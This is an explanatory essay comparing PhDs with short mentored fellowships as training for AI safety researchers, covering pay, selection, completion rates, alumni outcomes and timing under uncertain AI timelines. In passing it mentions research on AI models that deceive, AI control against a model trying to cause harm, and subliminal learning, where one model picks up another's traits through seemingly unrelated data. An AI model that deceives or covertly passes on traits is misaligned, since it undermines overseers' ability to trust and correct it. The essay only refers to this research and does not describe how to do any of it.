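# PhDs or Fast-Track Fellowships: Timing the Training of AI Safety Researchers When Timelines Are Uncertain

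## What are the training routes, and why is their timing a problem?

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways nobody intended. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, and look for ways to supervise systems that are better than their supervisors at some tasks. There are two main ways to train for this work. Slow training is any route that takes three years or more before a person works independently, and the usual example is the PhD. A fast-track program is a funded, mentored research fellowship that lasts weeks or months.

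Suppose a student finishes a computer science degree in December 2026 and wants to enter the field. If she applies for PhDs now, she would start in autumn 2027 and finish between 2030, on a short European schedule, and 2033, on a long American one. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from the University of Southern California's engineering school, pointed December graduates to a shorter route, a four-month paid fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. It starts in January 2027 and requires strong Python programming but no PhD, publications or earlier machine learning experience. If she applied in time and got in, she would finish around May 2027.

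She could in principle do both, since the fellowship starts in May and the PhD in autumn. But American universities generally want an answer to a funded PhD offer by April 15, before the fellowship begins, and a successful fellowship tends to lead to an extension or a job that continues past the start of the academic year. To choose well, she would need to know how much longer safety research by humans will matter, and forecasters disagree about that by many years.

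### The routes compared

An American PhD usually takes five or six years, and students can enter straight from a bachelor's degree. They spend most of the first year or two on courses and exams. The university waives tuition and pays a stipend, in computer science very roughly $35,000 to $55,000 a year, often in return for teaching or lab work. European PhDs take three or four years, but most require a master's degree first, which explains part of the difference in length. Germany, the Netherlands and the Nordic countries mostly employ doctoral students on a salary, while Britain pays a tax-free stipend that starts a little above £20,000 a year.

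On both continents, one professor normally supervises the student from start to finish, closely at first and more loosely later. The graduate leaves with a dissertation, usually several papers, and a degree that universities require for most faculty posts.

Some safety funders supplement PhD funding that comes from elsewhere. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* gives $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, plus a small wellbeing budget, to students who work on cooperation problems involving AI systems. In this round it doesn't cover tuition or living costs. Applications close on December 20, 2026, so the student above could still apply.

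She could also take a job as a research engineer, building and running a research team's experiments. This route has no fixed length and pays the most. Salaries at the leading American labs are commonly several hundred thousand dollars a year, though nonprofits pay less. A manager or senior researcher supervises the work and has usually already chosen the problem. The engineer gains experience with large systems and shared credit on some papers, but a company may keep part of the work private.

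Independent research is the least structured route. A philanthropic funder makes a grant, often for six months or a year, and the researcher picks the question. Nobody has a duty to supervise. The researcher has only the work produced in that time to show for it, which makes this a hard way to start.

The fellowships fall between these. Four of the best known are MATS, run by a Berkeley nonprofit of the same name; Astra, run by Constellation, a Berkeley research center; the Anthropic Fellows Program; and SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research. The terms below come from MATS, Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, Anthropic and SPAR.

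| Program and round | Length | Pay | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, full-time | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | A mentor and a research manager |
| Astra, September 2026 to February 2027 | About five months, full-time | $8,400 a month | Weekly meetings with a mentor and with a research manager |
| Anthropic Fellows, January 2027 | Four months, full-time | $4,615 a week | Anthropic researchers, who pitch the projects |
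| SPAR, spring 2026 | Three months, part-time and remote, 5 to 20 hours a week | None | A mentor on each project |

The Anthropic pay figure is what Anthropic advertised for its economics and policy stream. It comes to about $80,000 over four months, as much as a PhD student on $40,000 a year earns in two years. Pay has risen quickly. Anthropic offered $3,850 a week for the cohorts that began in May and July 2026, and MATS paid $5,000 a month as recently as its autumn 2026 round.

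Funding for experiments differs even more. Astra and Anthropic each budget around $15,000 a month per fellow for computing, and MATS budgets up to $16,000 in its technical streams. The Cooperative AI Foundation's allowance for a whole year is less than half of what these programs budget for a month. PhD students can often use their department's machines as well, so the real gap is smaller.

The advertised lengths are a little misleading, because many fellows stay on. MATS offers an extension of 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of applicants get it. When it advertised the summer 2026 round, MATS said about 75% of fellows continue. For most fellows, then, MATS lasts nine to fifteen months. Pivotal, a smaller London program, reports in *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* that about 70% of recent fellows went on to funded extensions of up to six months.

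A fellow typically leaves with a paper or a draft of one, a mentor who can vouch for the work, and some contacts among the people who hire. Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from the fellowship. Fellows don't get a degree, and Anthropic doesn't promise them a job. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows either, so a foreign student must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. MATS and Astra help with visas.

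The MATS Residency, a newer scheme, falls between the fast and slow routes. It supports experienced researchers for 6 to 24 months, and one of its tracks is a two-year staff post for people who would rather not do a PhD or a postdoc. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists the pay as $155,000 to $285,000 a year. The Residency takes at most 30 people a year and expects applicants to have a substantial body of work, which rules out nearly every new graduate.

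### The ladder of short programs

Few people start with MATS. Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that run AI safety talent programs, describe a common path that begins with BlueDot, continues through ARENA, SPAR and MATS, and leads to a job as a junior researcher. A guide by Mikhail, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, describes roughly the same path for people who want to do technical research.

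BlueDot comes first. Its two introductory courses last five and six days and are easy to get into. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London. It teaches engineering skills that later programs assume, such as how to build a transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models) and examine its inner workings. ARENA pays for travel and lodging, and anyone who doesn't get a place can work through the material online.

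Most people on this path first attempt research at SPAR, which requires no research experience. Mikhail sees the aim as a first strong result, ideally a paper at a major machine learning conference, which may take several rounds. SPAR looks for mentors with research experience at about the level of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow, so someone who finishes MATS can soon be supervising SPAR participants.

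The top programs are much harder to get into. Mikhail puts the chance of getting into SPAR in autumn 2025 at around 20% for someone who applied to three to five projects, and the acceptance rate for MATS in summer 2026 at around 5%. Larkin cites a rate near 1.6% for the Anthropic program.

Mikhail also has the impression, based only on anecdotes, that the median person admitted to a full-time paid fellowship already has a first-author paper at a top conference or something equivalent. Anthropic says applicants need no publications, but a program that doesn't require papers can still admit mostly people who have them. If Mikhail is right, the fast route takes longer than it appears to for anyone who starts without a paper. A month of ARENA, one or two rounds of SPAR, twelve weeks of MATS and an extension together take between thirteen months and nearly two years. That excludes waiting for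 programs to start. For example, applications for the MATS round that starts on January 19, 2027 closed on September 6. The total is still much shorter than a PhD, and a person can do the part-time programs alongside a job or a degree.

Kairos and Constellation count more than 20 research fellowships and expect them to take 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. For comparison, they estimate that a few thousand people already work as AI safety researchers, and MATS has 631 alumni from its whole history. The 2026 figure probably overstates the number of new researchers. It seems to count places rather than people, so someone who did SPAR in spring and MATS in autumn would be counted twice, and a SPAR place can take as little as five hours a week. Even half that many fellows would be a very large intake for a field with a known shortage of supervisors.

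### Timelines, deadlines and two ways to be wrong

In AI safety, a person's "timelines" are their probability distribution over when AI will reach some stated level of capability. For example, someone might give a 40% chance that AI will be able to do any office job by 2030 and an 80% chance by 2040. Two people can compare timelines only if they have the same level of capability in mind, and they often don't.

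A trainee's deadline is the point after which extra human safety research adds little. This may not be when artificial general intelligence arrives, however that is defined. It could come earlier, since Kairos and Constellation think it plausible that AI will automate safety research sooner than most other kinds of work. It could also come later, if people still have to choose the questions and check the answers long after AI can do most of the work in between. So even someone who is very confident about when artificial general intelligence will arrive may be unsure about the deadline.

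Training before the deadline builds human capital, the economists' term for skills and knowledge that raise the value of a person's later work. Some of it is quick to acquire, like fluency with a programming library. Research taste, the ability to tell which questions and projects are worth pursuing before spending months on them, usually takes longer. A research lead has research taste and can also generate and filter ideas, decide what to do when a result is unexpected, and supervise others. The field needs both leads and people who can carry out a project that someone else designed, and the argument over PhDs is largely about where leads come from.

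People can get the timing wrong in two ways. An early pivot means leaving or skipping slow training when there was still enough time to benefit from it. A late pivot means staying in slow training so long that they haven't finished it when the field needs them.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the deadline will fall in either 2029 or 2036, and that a PhD is worthwhile if at least three working years follow it. The student is considering a five-year program that ends in 2032. If the deadline is 2029, it will fall in her second year, when she has finished her courses and perhaps published one paper, and enrolling will have been a late pivot. If it is 2036, she would have had four good working years after graduating, so skipping the PhD will have been an early pivot. If the earlier date has probability *p*, enrolling carries a risk *p* of a late pivot, while going straight to a fellowship and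 a job carries a risk 1 − *p* of an early one. At *p* = 0.3, enrolling is a mistake 30% of the time and skipping is a mistake 70% of the time. The choice also depends on the harm from each mistake, since one may do much more harm than the other.

She could start the PhD and leave if AI progress speeds up. This helps, since she will know more in 2028 than she does now, but she would still have to choose when to leave without knowing how much time is left. If she quits at the first alarming result, she will sometimes quit over a false alarm, years before she needed to. If she waits until she is sure, there may be little left to do. Any rule that makes her quicker to leave lowers the risk of leaving too late and raises the risk of leaving too early. To lower both risks at once, she needs either better evidence about the deadline or training that becomes useful sooner.

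Pivoting too late is also easier to notice afterwards than pivoting too early. The deadline has passed and the researcher is only half-trained. But someone who skipped the PhD too early still has a job and some papers, and nobody can observe the researcher she would otherwise have become. If people in the field learn only from the mistakes they can see, they will tend to correct for late pivots and overlook early ones.

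Funders and program directors face the same choice for hundreds of people at a time. Trainees who read the same forecasts and apply to the same programs are likely to err in the same direction, so their mistakes add up instead of cancelling out. If most people entering in 2027 skip the PhD and the deadline is 2036, few will be finishing one in 2032. If most enroll and the deadline is 2029, nearly all of those who enrolled will be in their second year when it arrives.

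## What does a PhD teach that a short program does not?

A student loses something by skipping a PhD only if it would have taught her things she couldn't learn faster elsewhere. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (March 2024), Gleave, Ortega and McGowan argued that it usually would if she wants to become a research lead. Ortega and McGowan wrote the first draft from conversations with Adam Gleave, and the opinions are mostly his. Gleave did a PhD at Berkeley and runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that works on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend).

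### Where research taste comes from

Gleave thinks it typically takes around five years to become a research lead, though this is a judgement rather than a measurement. A PhD also takes about five years, so if most of the leads Gleave knows have PhDs, the figure may partly reflect the length of the degree.

The skill is slow to learn because nobody can practise it directly. In a technical field, someone who only has ideas rarely makes progress. The trainee has to work on many projects and see which ones fail. Strong programming or mathematical ability makes each attempt faster, but she still has to learn from the attempts.

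How fast she learns then depends on how often she finds out that an idea was bad. Testing an idea by experiment can easily take six months, so on her own she could test about ten in five years. An experienced mentor can often tell from a conversation whether an idea is promising. If she brings her mentor an idea every week, she will get more than 200 judgments in the same five years, with reasons. Gleave advises students to learn to predict these judgments, and those of other professors, postdocs and senior students. At some point she will start to disagree with her advisor, which Gleave takes as a sign that she is becoming a research lead.

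The figure of 200 is a high estimate, because few students have a new idea every week and most meetings are about the project already under way. An advisor's verdict is also only a prediction. The student has to finish some projects, including one or two that her advisor disliked, to learn where the advisor's judgement fails, and more conversation won't speed that up. This is probably the best reason to think that research taste takes years to develop.

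Gleave's other main argument is that a PhD gives students freedom. They have more or less guaranteed funding for three to five years, and with a hands-off advisor they can work on almost anything. That is long enough to try two or more risky research agendas, so one can fail completely. The pressure to publish also teaches students to write for machine learning researchers outside the safety community. Gleave admits that many students waste the freedom on low-risk, incremental work.

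How much freedom a PhD student has depends partly on who funds her. According to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), American departments commonly promise three or four years of support if the student makes good progress. Much of the money comes from research assistantships, which usually tie the student to one advisor and one grant. Grants from the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy can have quite specific requirements, while those from the National Science Foundation allow more freedom. Fellowships allow the most, but the foundation's main graduate program awarded only 207 in computing in 2025.

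Short programs also offer a weekly meeting with a mentor. A MATS fellow gets about a dozen in twelve weeks, or around sixty with a full year's extension. In the comments under *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, one reader took the popularity of MATS and Astra as a sign that many researchers would happily give someone half an hour a week. Another replied that a PhD student gets this for years, and probably often needs years of it. The first reader agreed that MATS was no replacement, but suspected that many of its mentors would keep mentoring fellows long after the program if they got along. If so, a trainee who kept the same mentor and had an income could get much of what Gleave values outside a university.

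A single short project is probably not enough for a fellow to become an independent researcher. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It reports that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to show whether someone is independent or only works well under close supervision. Becoming independent probably takes at least as long as showing it.

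### Independent research and engineering jobs

Gleave compares the PhD mainly with independent research and with jobs where people carry out someone else's ideas. Independent researchers usually work alone, which is bad for motivation, and without a mentor they get feedback only once per project. This may be a small problem in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, because experiments there produce results quickly. It is a much bigger problem in areas where an idea takes months to test. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week, and that comments on a document every three months are not enough.

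Research engineers learn to build and run experiments faster than PhD students do, but because their questions are already set, they get little practice choosing questions and learning from bad choices. Safety nonprofits often have a fixed agenda too, and in 2024 Gleave thought many of their staff were too junior to mentor well. A research assistant at a university also works on other people's ideas, but the projects are usually publishable and the professor can write a strong letter for a PhD application.

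Gleave still thinks a year or two in such a job can be a good start. New PhD students often begin by working under a more senior student, and someone who arrives with experience may be able to skip that stage. The drawback is that PhD pay feels much worse after an industry salary than after an undergraduate degree.

Not everyone accepts this ranking. In the same comment thread, one reader guessed that five years as a research engineer teaches research skills at least as well as most PhDs. Another had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree, after publishing papers with little mentoring. That reader got direct mentoring from a manager there, sought advice from many other researchers and spent substantial time on questions of their own choosing, but warned others not to generalize from such an unusual case.

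People disagree partly because they have different PhDs and different jobs in mind. Gleave says the best option on one route usually beats the median option on another. For instance, a machine learning engineer at a top safety nonprofit is probably better off than a PhD student in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety. For a student choosing between offers, the quality of each mentor probably matters more than which route is better in general.

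Gleave doesn't think a PhD is the best preparation for most safety work. Gleave suggests that someone who wants to excel at contributing to experiments join a great team as a research engineer. A PhD is also of limited use for communications, project management, operations, and recruiting and training people for the field. Gleave acknowledges that new agendas may not be worth much. If present approaches to safety are more or less enough, the most valuable work may be to implement and scale them.

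The *AI safety technical research career review* from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, divides people similarly. It says that strong software engineers could apply for contributor roles right away, and that anyone who could get into a top-ten machine learning PhD would be on track to become a research lead. Gleave reviewed the article before publication, so it is not independent support.

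### The objections

The harshest critic in the comments on Gleave's post argued that many PhDs teach bad research. According to this commenter, students learn poor methods and clever-sounding writing that hides the point, become possessive about ideas, and sometimes have an incentive to commit fraud. The commenter thought almost any other job would be better preparation unless the advisor does clear and honest work.

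Gleave agreed that some labs are like this, and advised applicants to read an advisor's papers closely and ask the advisor's students hard questions. But Gleave thought a PhD teaches useful habits even without a stellar advisor. Students learn to compare a new method with a simple baseline, repeat an experiment with different random seeds in case the first result was luck, and report confidence intervals. Gleave often finds these missing from safety research by people who have neither done a PhD nor worked closely with an experienced researcher.

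This is a good defense of PhDs as training in competent work, but it gives little support to the larger claim. A careful mentor could teach someone to run baselines and multiple seeds in a few months, and research taste was supposed to be the part that takes five years. Another commenter, with a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, guessed that students usually spend less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programs, which would be under three weeks over five years. That is only a guess, and from a different field, but it is far less than the weekly practice Gleave describes.

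A PhD trains people to predict whether a project will work. But Gleave mostly agrees with the critics that it does very little to teach them to judge whether the result would matter for safety, because universities reward publishable results either way. Gleave suggests that students make up for this by going to safety conferences, working from a safety hub, interning with a safety team, or starting a reading group in which one person defends a researcher's agenda and everyone else attacks it.

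*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by someone who quit an AI safety PhD in Germany, argues that people inside AI companies hear about urgent safety problems as they come up, while academics often have to invent a problem, convince themselves that it is important and then spend years on it. This seems a serious objection, since judging what matters is half of research taste. A fellowship with a mentor who works on safety every day may well teach more of that half in a few months than an ordinary computer science department does in years. But a student can do a fellowship during her PhD, as a commenter on the post noted, so this is more a reason to do both than to skip the PhD.

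The former student also disputes the point about feedback. A PhD project can last months or years, and students learn whether anyone wanted the result only long after they finish. They may see their supervisor once a week, and the supervisor may know little about their topic. Gleave describes much the same weekly meeting but disagrees about how much a typical supervisor can say in it. Both think the mentor's quality matters enormously.

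The two accounts agree more about mental health. The former student was unhappy and unproductive, saw the same in other students, and blames long solitary projects, weak supervision and the randomness of peer review. Gleave says graduate students' mental health is notoriously bad, and advises people at high risk to seriously consider other routes. Gleave enjoyed the PhD, though, and thinks many of its miseries come with any attempt to become a research lead. Gleave says independent researchers and staff at some alignment nonprofits may be just as badly off, while people in more structured jobs often do better.

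That reply explains why the work is hard, but it doesn't make the work bearable for a particular person. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* suggests that personal fit matters much more for PhDs than for most career decisions, which seems right. A miserable student can also leave, as *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out.

The last common objection is that employers don't ask for the degree. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* says people in machine learning and AI safety care about good work, not credentials, and notes that the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees. Commenters on Gleave's post said that OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without PhDs. They thought Google DeepMind had required one for research scientists but was becoming less strict.

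MATS Research's interviews give this some support. Organizations learn far more from having worked with a candidate, or from a trusted colleague who has, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. Generic academic references count for little, because every professor says their students are brilliant. MATS has an interest in this finding, since it supplies the kind of reference employers want. Still, a real drawback of doing a PhD under a professor whom nobody in AI safety knows is that the professor's reference will carry little weight there.

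This is consistent with Gleave's advice, because he recommends the PhD for the training, not the certificate. MATS Research also describes research taste as perhaps the most essential skill for technical work, and the hardest to cultivate. Even the former student lists building research taste as a good reason to do a PhD. The objection does show that a student shouldn't enroll just to be employable, and that she should at least check first whether she can get a research job directly.

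### Teaching or selection?

If people with PhDs do have better research taste, they might have learned it during the PhD, or they might be people who would have developed it anywhere. Top departments are very selective. According to the National Academies, the University of Washington's computer science department received about 3,000 applications for 2022–2023 and admitted 150. Departments traditionally look for research experience, so many of those students had started learning to do research before they arrived.

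Most people Gleave has seen work under a flawed advisor turned out to be fine researchers, but Gleave concedes that "the admission process to the PhD might be doing a lot of work here." The same doubt applies to fellowships. The top ones are about as hard to get into, so comparing successful fellows with successful PhD graduates would mostly compare two groups who were already very good.

Figures on how many research leads have PhDs are hard to find. Gleave had the impression that most leads at the industry labs do. Well-known exceptions include Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, who has no undergraduate degree. According to *AI safety researcher career review*, Olah began with independent machine learning research and then got an internship at Google Brain. Someone once checked the staff pages and LinkedIn profiles of three safety nonprofits and found that one in eight researchers at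 Redwood Research, five of eleven at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and half at the Alignment Research Center had at least started a PhD. That count covers all research staff, so it is weak evidence about leads.

Even a better count of leads with PhDs wouldn't show whether the degree helps people become leads, because it would leave out everyone who tried a route and didn't become a lead. If PhD holders made up 60% of leads but 80% of the people who set out to become leads, they would have succeeded at a lower rate than everyone else.

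Following people who had the same choice would be more useful. A researcher could find everyone who, in a given year, was admitted to a strong PhD program and also had an offer of safety work, and eight years later compare those who chose the PhD with those who chose the work. Universities would have admitted both groups, so their selection couldn't explain a difference between them. The applicants' own preferences still could explain it, since those who chose the PhD might have cared more about having their own ideas. A funder could avoid this problem by awarding PhD scholarships by lottery among equally good applicants. Either study would produce results long after students applying now had to decide.

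Gleave describes part of the skill as predicting how projects will turn out, which could be tested more quickly. Someone could collect descriptions of fifty finished but unpublished projects, hide the results, and ask new PhD students which ones worked. Engineers and former fellows would take the same test, and those with scores similar to the students' would serve as the comparison group. Two years later, both groups would judge a fresh set of projects. If the PhD students improved more, that would be good evidence that the PhD teaches this skill. The test has to follow the same people, since fifth-year students may do better than first-years simply because the weaker ones have left. It would cover only whether a project works, and judging whether the project matters for safety would need a separate test.

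### How long it takes, and how many finish

The official American figures are a little worse than the usual "five or six years" suggests. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) surveys people who earn doctorates at American universities. NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients* covers the 2,595 people who graduated in those fields in 2024. The median graduate was almost 31, and the median time to the degree depends on the starting point:

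| Counting from | Median years |
|---|---|
| Start of the doctoral program | 5.7 |
| Start of any graduate study | 7.0 |
| Bachelor's degree | 8.3 |

The 5.7-year figure is the most relevant for a student who goes straight into a PhD, because the longer figures include earlier master's degrees and time spent outside university. A student who starts in autumn 2027 would typically finish in 2033.

PhDs in these fields have become somewhat shorter. The median time from the start of graduate study was 7.8 years in 2018, according to the National Academies. But the Computing Research Association's *Time to Degree in Computing* (2014) found that under 10% of recent graduates had finished within five years of entering graduate school, and a tenth had taken more than fourteen. The slowest had probably studied part-time or taken years off.

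All these figures leave out people who never graduate, and in computing that has been a large group. The Council of Graduate Schools followed students who started PhDs between 1992 and 1995. *Ph.D. Completion and Attrition* (Sowell, 2008) reports that 57% of students across all fields had finished after ten years, but only 41% in computer science. CRA reports from the same project that about a quarter of the computing students had left within two years and about half within ten. It also notes that the dot-com boom during this period gave these students unusually good reasons to leave, and that the data came from only 17 computing programs.

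More recent completion rates are higher. According to the National Academies, 67% of the engineering and computer science PhD students who started at the University of California between 2009 and 2014 finished within eight years. The rate for computer science alone may be lower, since engineers finished much more often than computer scientists in the older data. A student entering a good program now might roughly estimate her chance of finishing at around 60%. Some of those who don't finish will leave for a better job, not because they failed. Leaving is still very tempting, since new computer science graduates start at an average salary of about $107,500, nearly double the highest PhD stipends.

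### A PhD is partly a job

One commenter on Gleave's post pointed out that PhD students spend most of their time doing research, so for a student who works on AI safety, only part of those 5.7 years is delay. Suppose she spends a year and a half on courses and about four years on safety research, and that her research is worth half as much as a full-time researcher's. By graduation she will have done the equivalent of about two years of full-time safety research. If she writes her dissertation on something unrelated, she will have done none, and will also have had less practice judging what matters for safety.

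The value of half is invented, and it could easily be lower. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* argues that most academic papers have no effect on the world, whereas a researcher inside a company can put a solution straight into use. University labs also have much less computing power and often no access to the inner workings of the most advanced models. The former student calls this a medium-sized problem, though they regularly gave up on ideas that needed more computing power. Academics can still study smaller models, build benchmarks, look for ways to make models misbehave, and run small experiments on large ones.

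By taking a PhD place, the student may add safety research that would not otherwise have happened. If she turns the place down, the former student notes, it may go to someone with no interest in safety, whereas a safety organization will probably fill a job she turns down with someone else who cares about it. A professor from outside AI safety also adds supervision, which the organizations MATS Research interviewed are short of. But such a professor is less likely to know which results matter for safety, so the student would need to find someone else who does.

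## How well do fast-track fellowships produce researchers?

Most published evidence on fellowships is about jobs. Programs survey their alumni and usually report that a large majority now work in AI safety. But a person can hold a safety job for years without choosing a research question or supervising anyone, so high employment is only weak evidence that a program produces research leads. The programs are also young. MATS ran its first program in the winter of 2021–22, so its earliest alumni have only just had the five years that Gleave thinks it takes to become a lead.

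### The early MATS cohorts

In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of them, or 46%, replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on AI control (ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%.

About 85 alumni didn't reply. If none of them worked on alignment, the true share of alumni who did was 36%, and if all of them did, it was 90%. It was probably somewhat below the 78% found among respondents, because people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it. The label "independent researcher" is also hard to interpret, since some may have had a grant and a good agenda, while others were between jobs. One respondent had been applying for safety positions for years and found it too stressful to work on short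 grants.

By then 68% of the respondents had published alignment research, most often as a post on LessWrong. When MATS asked what part the program had played, 78% said the publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without it. Another 14% said that MATS had sped it up by one to six months, and 10% said by more than six months. The 78% is presumably a share of those who had published, since only 68% of all respondents had. It also combines two different answers, and someone who says a paper "possibly" wouldn't have happened may still think that it would have.

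The founders are more interesting evidence about research leads, because someone who starts a research organization has to set its direction and supervise people. One respondent said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, would not exist without MATS. Another thought MATS had brought forward the research agenda behind the nonprofit Timaeus by more than a year. But some founders may have learned to lead research before they joined MATS, since a fifth of the respondents had a PhD.

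The fifth cohort, in winter 2023–24, allows a rough comparison between what mentors expected and what happened. MATS asked mentors what 56 of the scholars could achieve. The mentors thought 77% could publish a first-author paper at a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI lab's safety team, and 16% could found a safety research organization. On average, the scholars thought their own research taste had improved by 1.35 points out of ten.

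Thirty-six scholars then did a four-month extension. MATS contacted them again about five months after it ended, but only 18 replied. Of these, 11 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, 4 (22%) were doing a PhD, and 3 (17%) had no job. Most scholars had hoped to join a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced models. MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do this and succeeded, though one person joined a lab in a role outside safety.

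This suggests that a mentor's opinion at the end of a program is a poor substitute for checking later what scholars have achieved. The mentors may still have been right, since they had estimated what scholars could achieve, not what they would achieve within a year, and few positions were available.

The same follow-up suggests that the main program was too short to finish a project. Scholars generally felt that after ten weeks they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. With four more months, about 75% of them published something. MATS also reports that 57% had a peer-reviewed paper, but it describes this figure in one place as a share of the whole group and in another as a share of those who published, which would make it 43% of the whole group.

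### How many alumni stay in AI safety?

When MATS announced its ninth program, it said that 80% of the alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded startups in the field. For summer 2026, MATS gave a figure of about 80% for all alumni. For autumn 2026, it again limited the figure to those who graduated before 2025. The cutoff makes sense because many recent fellows are still in the extension, but it also leaves out several of the largest cohorts. None of the three announcements explains how MATS got the figure or what counts as working in AI safety.

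In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay reached a similar number. He collected 647 LinkedIn profiles of alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS, Pivotal and several that train people for policy work or journalism, and estimated that around 80% were still working in AI safety. When a surprised reader asked how he had defined this, Clay replied that he had no formal definition and "was eyeballing it a bit". He also estimated that 4.5%, or about 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams.

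Using LinkedIn data probably makes retention look higher than it is. Clay could only find people who mention their fellowship on their profile, and people who have moved to unrelated careers have less reason to mention it. Some of the profiles also belonged to people who were still in a fellowship.

Clay's counts of repeat fellowships are more reliable because they required less judgement. Of the people in the data, 11.1% took another fellowship after the one Clay was studying, and 12.4% had taken one before it. The share who took another afterwards was 20.2% at ERA in Cambridge, 14.9% at Pivotal and 6.9% at MATS. Clay thought a rate above 10% was inefficient, since none of the nine programs is meant to be much more advanced than the others.

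A commenter on Clay's post offered the more sympathetic explanation that some people need six months of funding and mentoring to change careers and others need three. This would also help explain the low figure for MATS, since most of its fellows stay on for the extension.

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed its alumni again and got 123 replies. The results are on an unsigned website dated May 2026, along with a long study of how MATS selects its fellows. MATS's selection analysis (2026) draws on internal application records and mentors' ratings, and recommends changes to the next round, so its author almost certainly worked for MATS. A note about a form error "saved to project memory" suggests that an AI coding agent did some of the work. Some of the text doesn't match the tables.

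MATS's analysis of where alumni go covers 106 of the survey replies. Adding up its table gives about 68 people who had published something since MATS and about 35 who had a paper at a top conference. Without the latest cohort, which had hardly had time to publish, the shares are 77% and 40%. These shares probably overstate the rates for all alumni, because successful people were more likely to answer.

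The employment columns are hard to believe. They list 94% of the 18 people from the most recent extension as working at AI safety organizations and 100% as working at frontier labs. Both figures could be true only if nearly everyone worked at a lab that also counted as a safety organization. But according to the text, 50% to 80% or more work at safety nonprofits and companies, so a coding error seems more likely.

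The text and the table are also inconsistent about how MATS helped. According to the text, alumni credit connections and a stronger résumé more often than skills, but in the table better research or technical skills come first, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The text is right only if the last three are added together, for a total of 75. In the 2024 survey, too, more alumni said MATS improved their skills (49%) than said it gave them credentials employers could recognize (38%). Alumni seem to think they learned something, but neither survey tested their skills before and after the program.

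### Anthropic, Astra, LASR Labs and SPAR

Anthropic's program has the clearest employment result, because the company hires many of the fellows itself. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and Anthropic says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined it full-time to work on safety. In an earlier job post, Anthropic said that over 40% had received a full-time offer, and in a 2026 post it gave a range of 25% to 50%. These figures could all be accurate for different cohorts, since some fellows turn offers down.

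A job offer from Anthropic is better evidence of ability than an alumni survey, because the company has watched the fellow work for four months and will bear the consequences of a bad hire. Several fellows' projects have also become well known. One group discovered subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits by training on apparently unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. But mentors propose the projects, so even an excellent paper is mostly evidence that a fellow can carry out and develop someone else's idea.

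The program's publication rate has fallen as the program has grown. The program was meant for 10 to 15 people, and according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, more than 80% of the first cohort produced papers. The rate for all fellows is now just over 65%. Larger cohorts may be weaker on average, or recent fellows may still be writing their papers.

Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* reports that over 80% of Astra's first cohort have full-time AI safety jobs, but doesn't give the size of the cohort. It also quotes Aryan Bhatt, who worked with a mentor from the nonprofit Redwood Research during Astra, got a job there, now runs a team and has since become an Astra mentor. A fast-track program would need to produce careers like this regularly to replace a PhD, but a program naturally picks its best examples for its website.

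LASR Labs, a London program, puts participants in teams of three or four to write a paper with a supervisor. It says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and that half the papers from its spring 2025 cohort were accepted at NeurIPS, one of the top machine learning conferences. That acceptance rate is impressive, though a small cohort writes only a handful of papers. Thomas-Walters (2026) points out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* that the 90% figure appears only in recruitment posts, and that LASR has never published an impact report.

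There is no rate for SPAR. Kairos, which runs it, identified around 80 people who took full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after one of its programs, in what it called a "shallow retrospective". The count includes people from Pathfinder, its program for student organizers. Kairos doesn't give the number of participants it checked, but SPAR alone expected to take over 500 people in a single round. The share is probably much lower than at MATS, as one would expect from a part-time program for beginners.

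The organizers of AI Safety Camp, another part-time program for newcomers, paid for an outside evaluation. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimated that 5% to 10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. The roughly tenfold gap between this estimate and MATS's figure is not a reliable measure of which program trains people better, because the camp takes people at an earlier stage and Arb was trying to count the researchers it had produced, whereas MATS counts everyone who now works in the field.

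### How programs choose their fellows

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. About 120 got offers, and about 63 more were waitlisted. Pivotal typically accepts around 3% of applicants and says similar programs accept 1% to 5%. As with PhDs, selection alone could explain much of the success of these programs' alumni.

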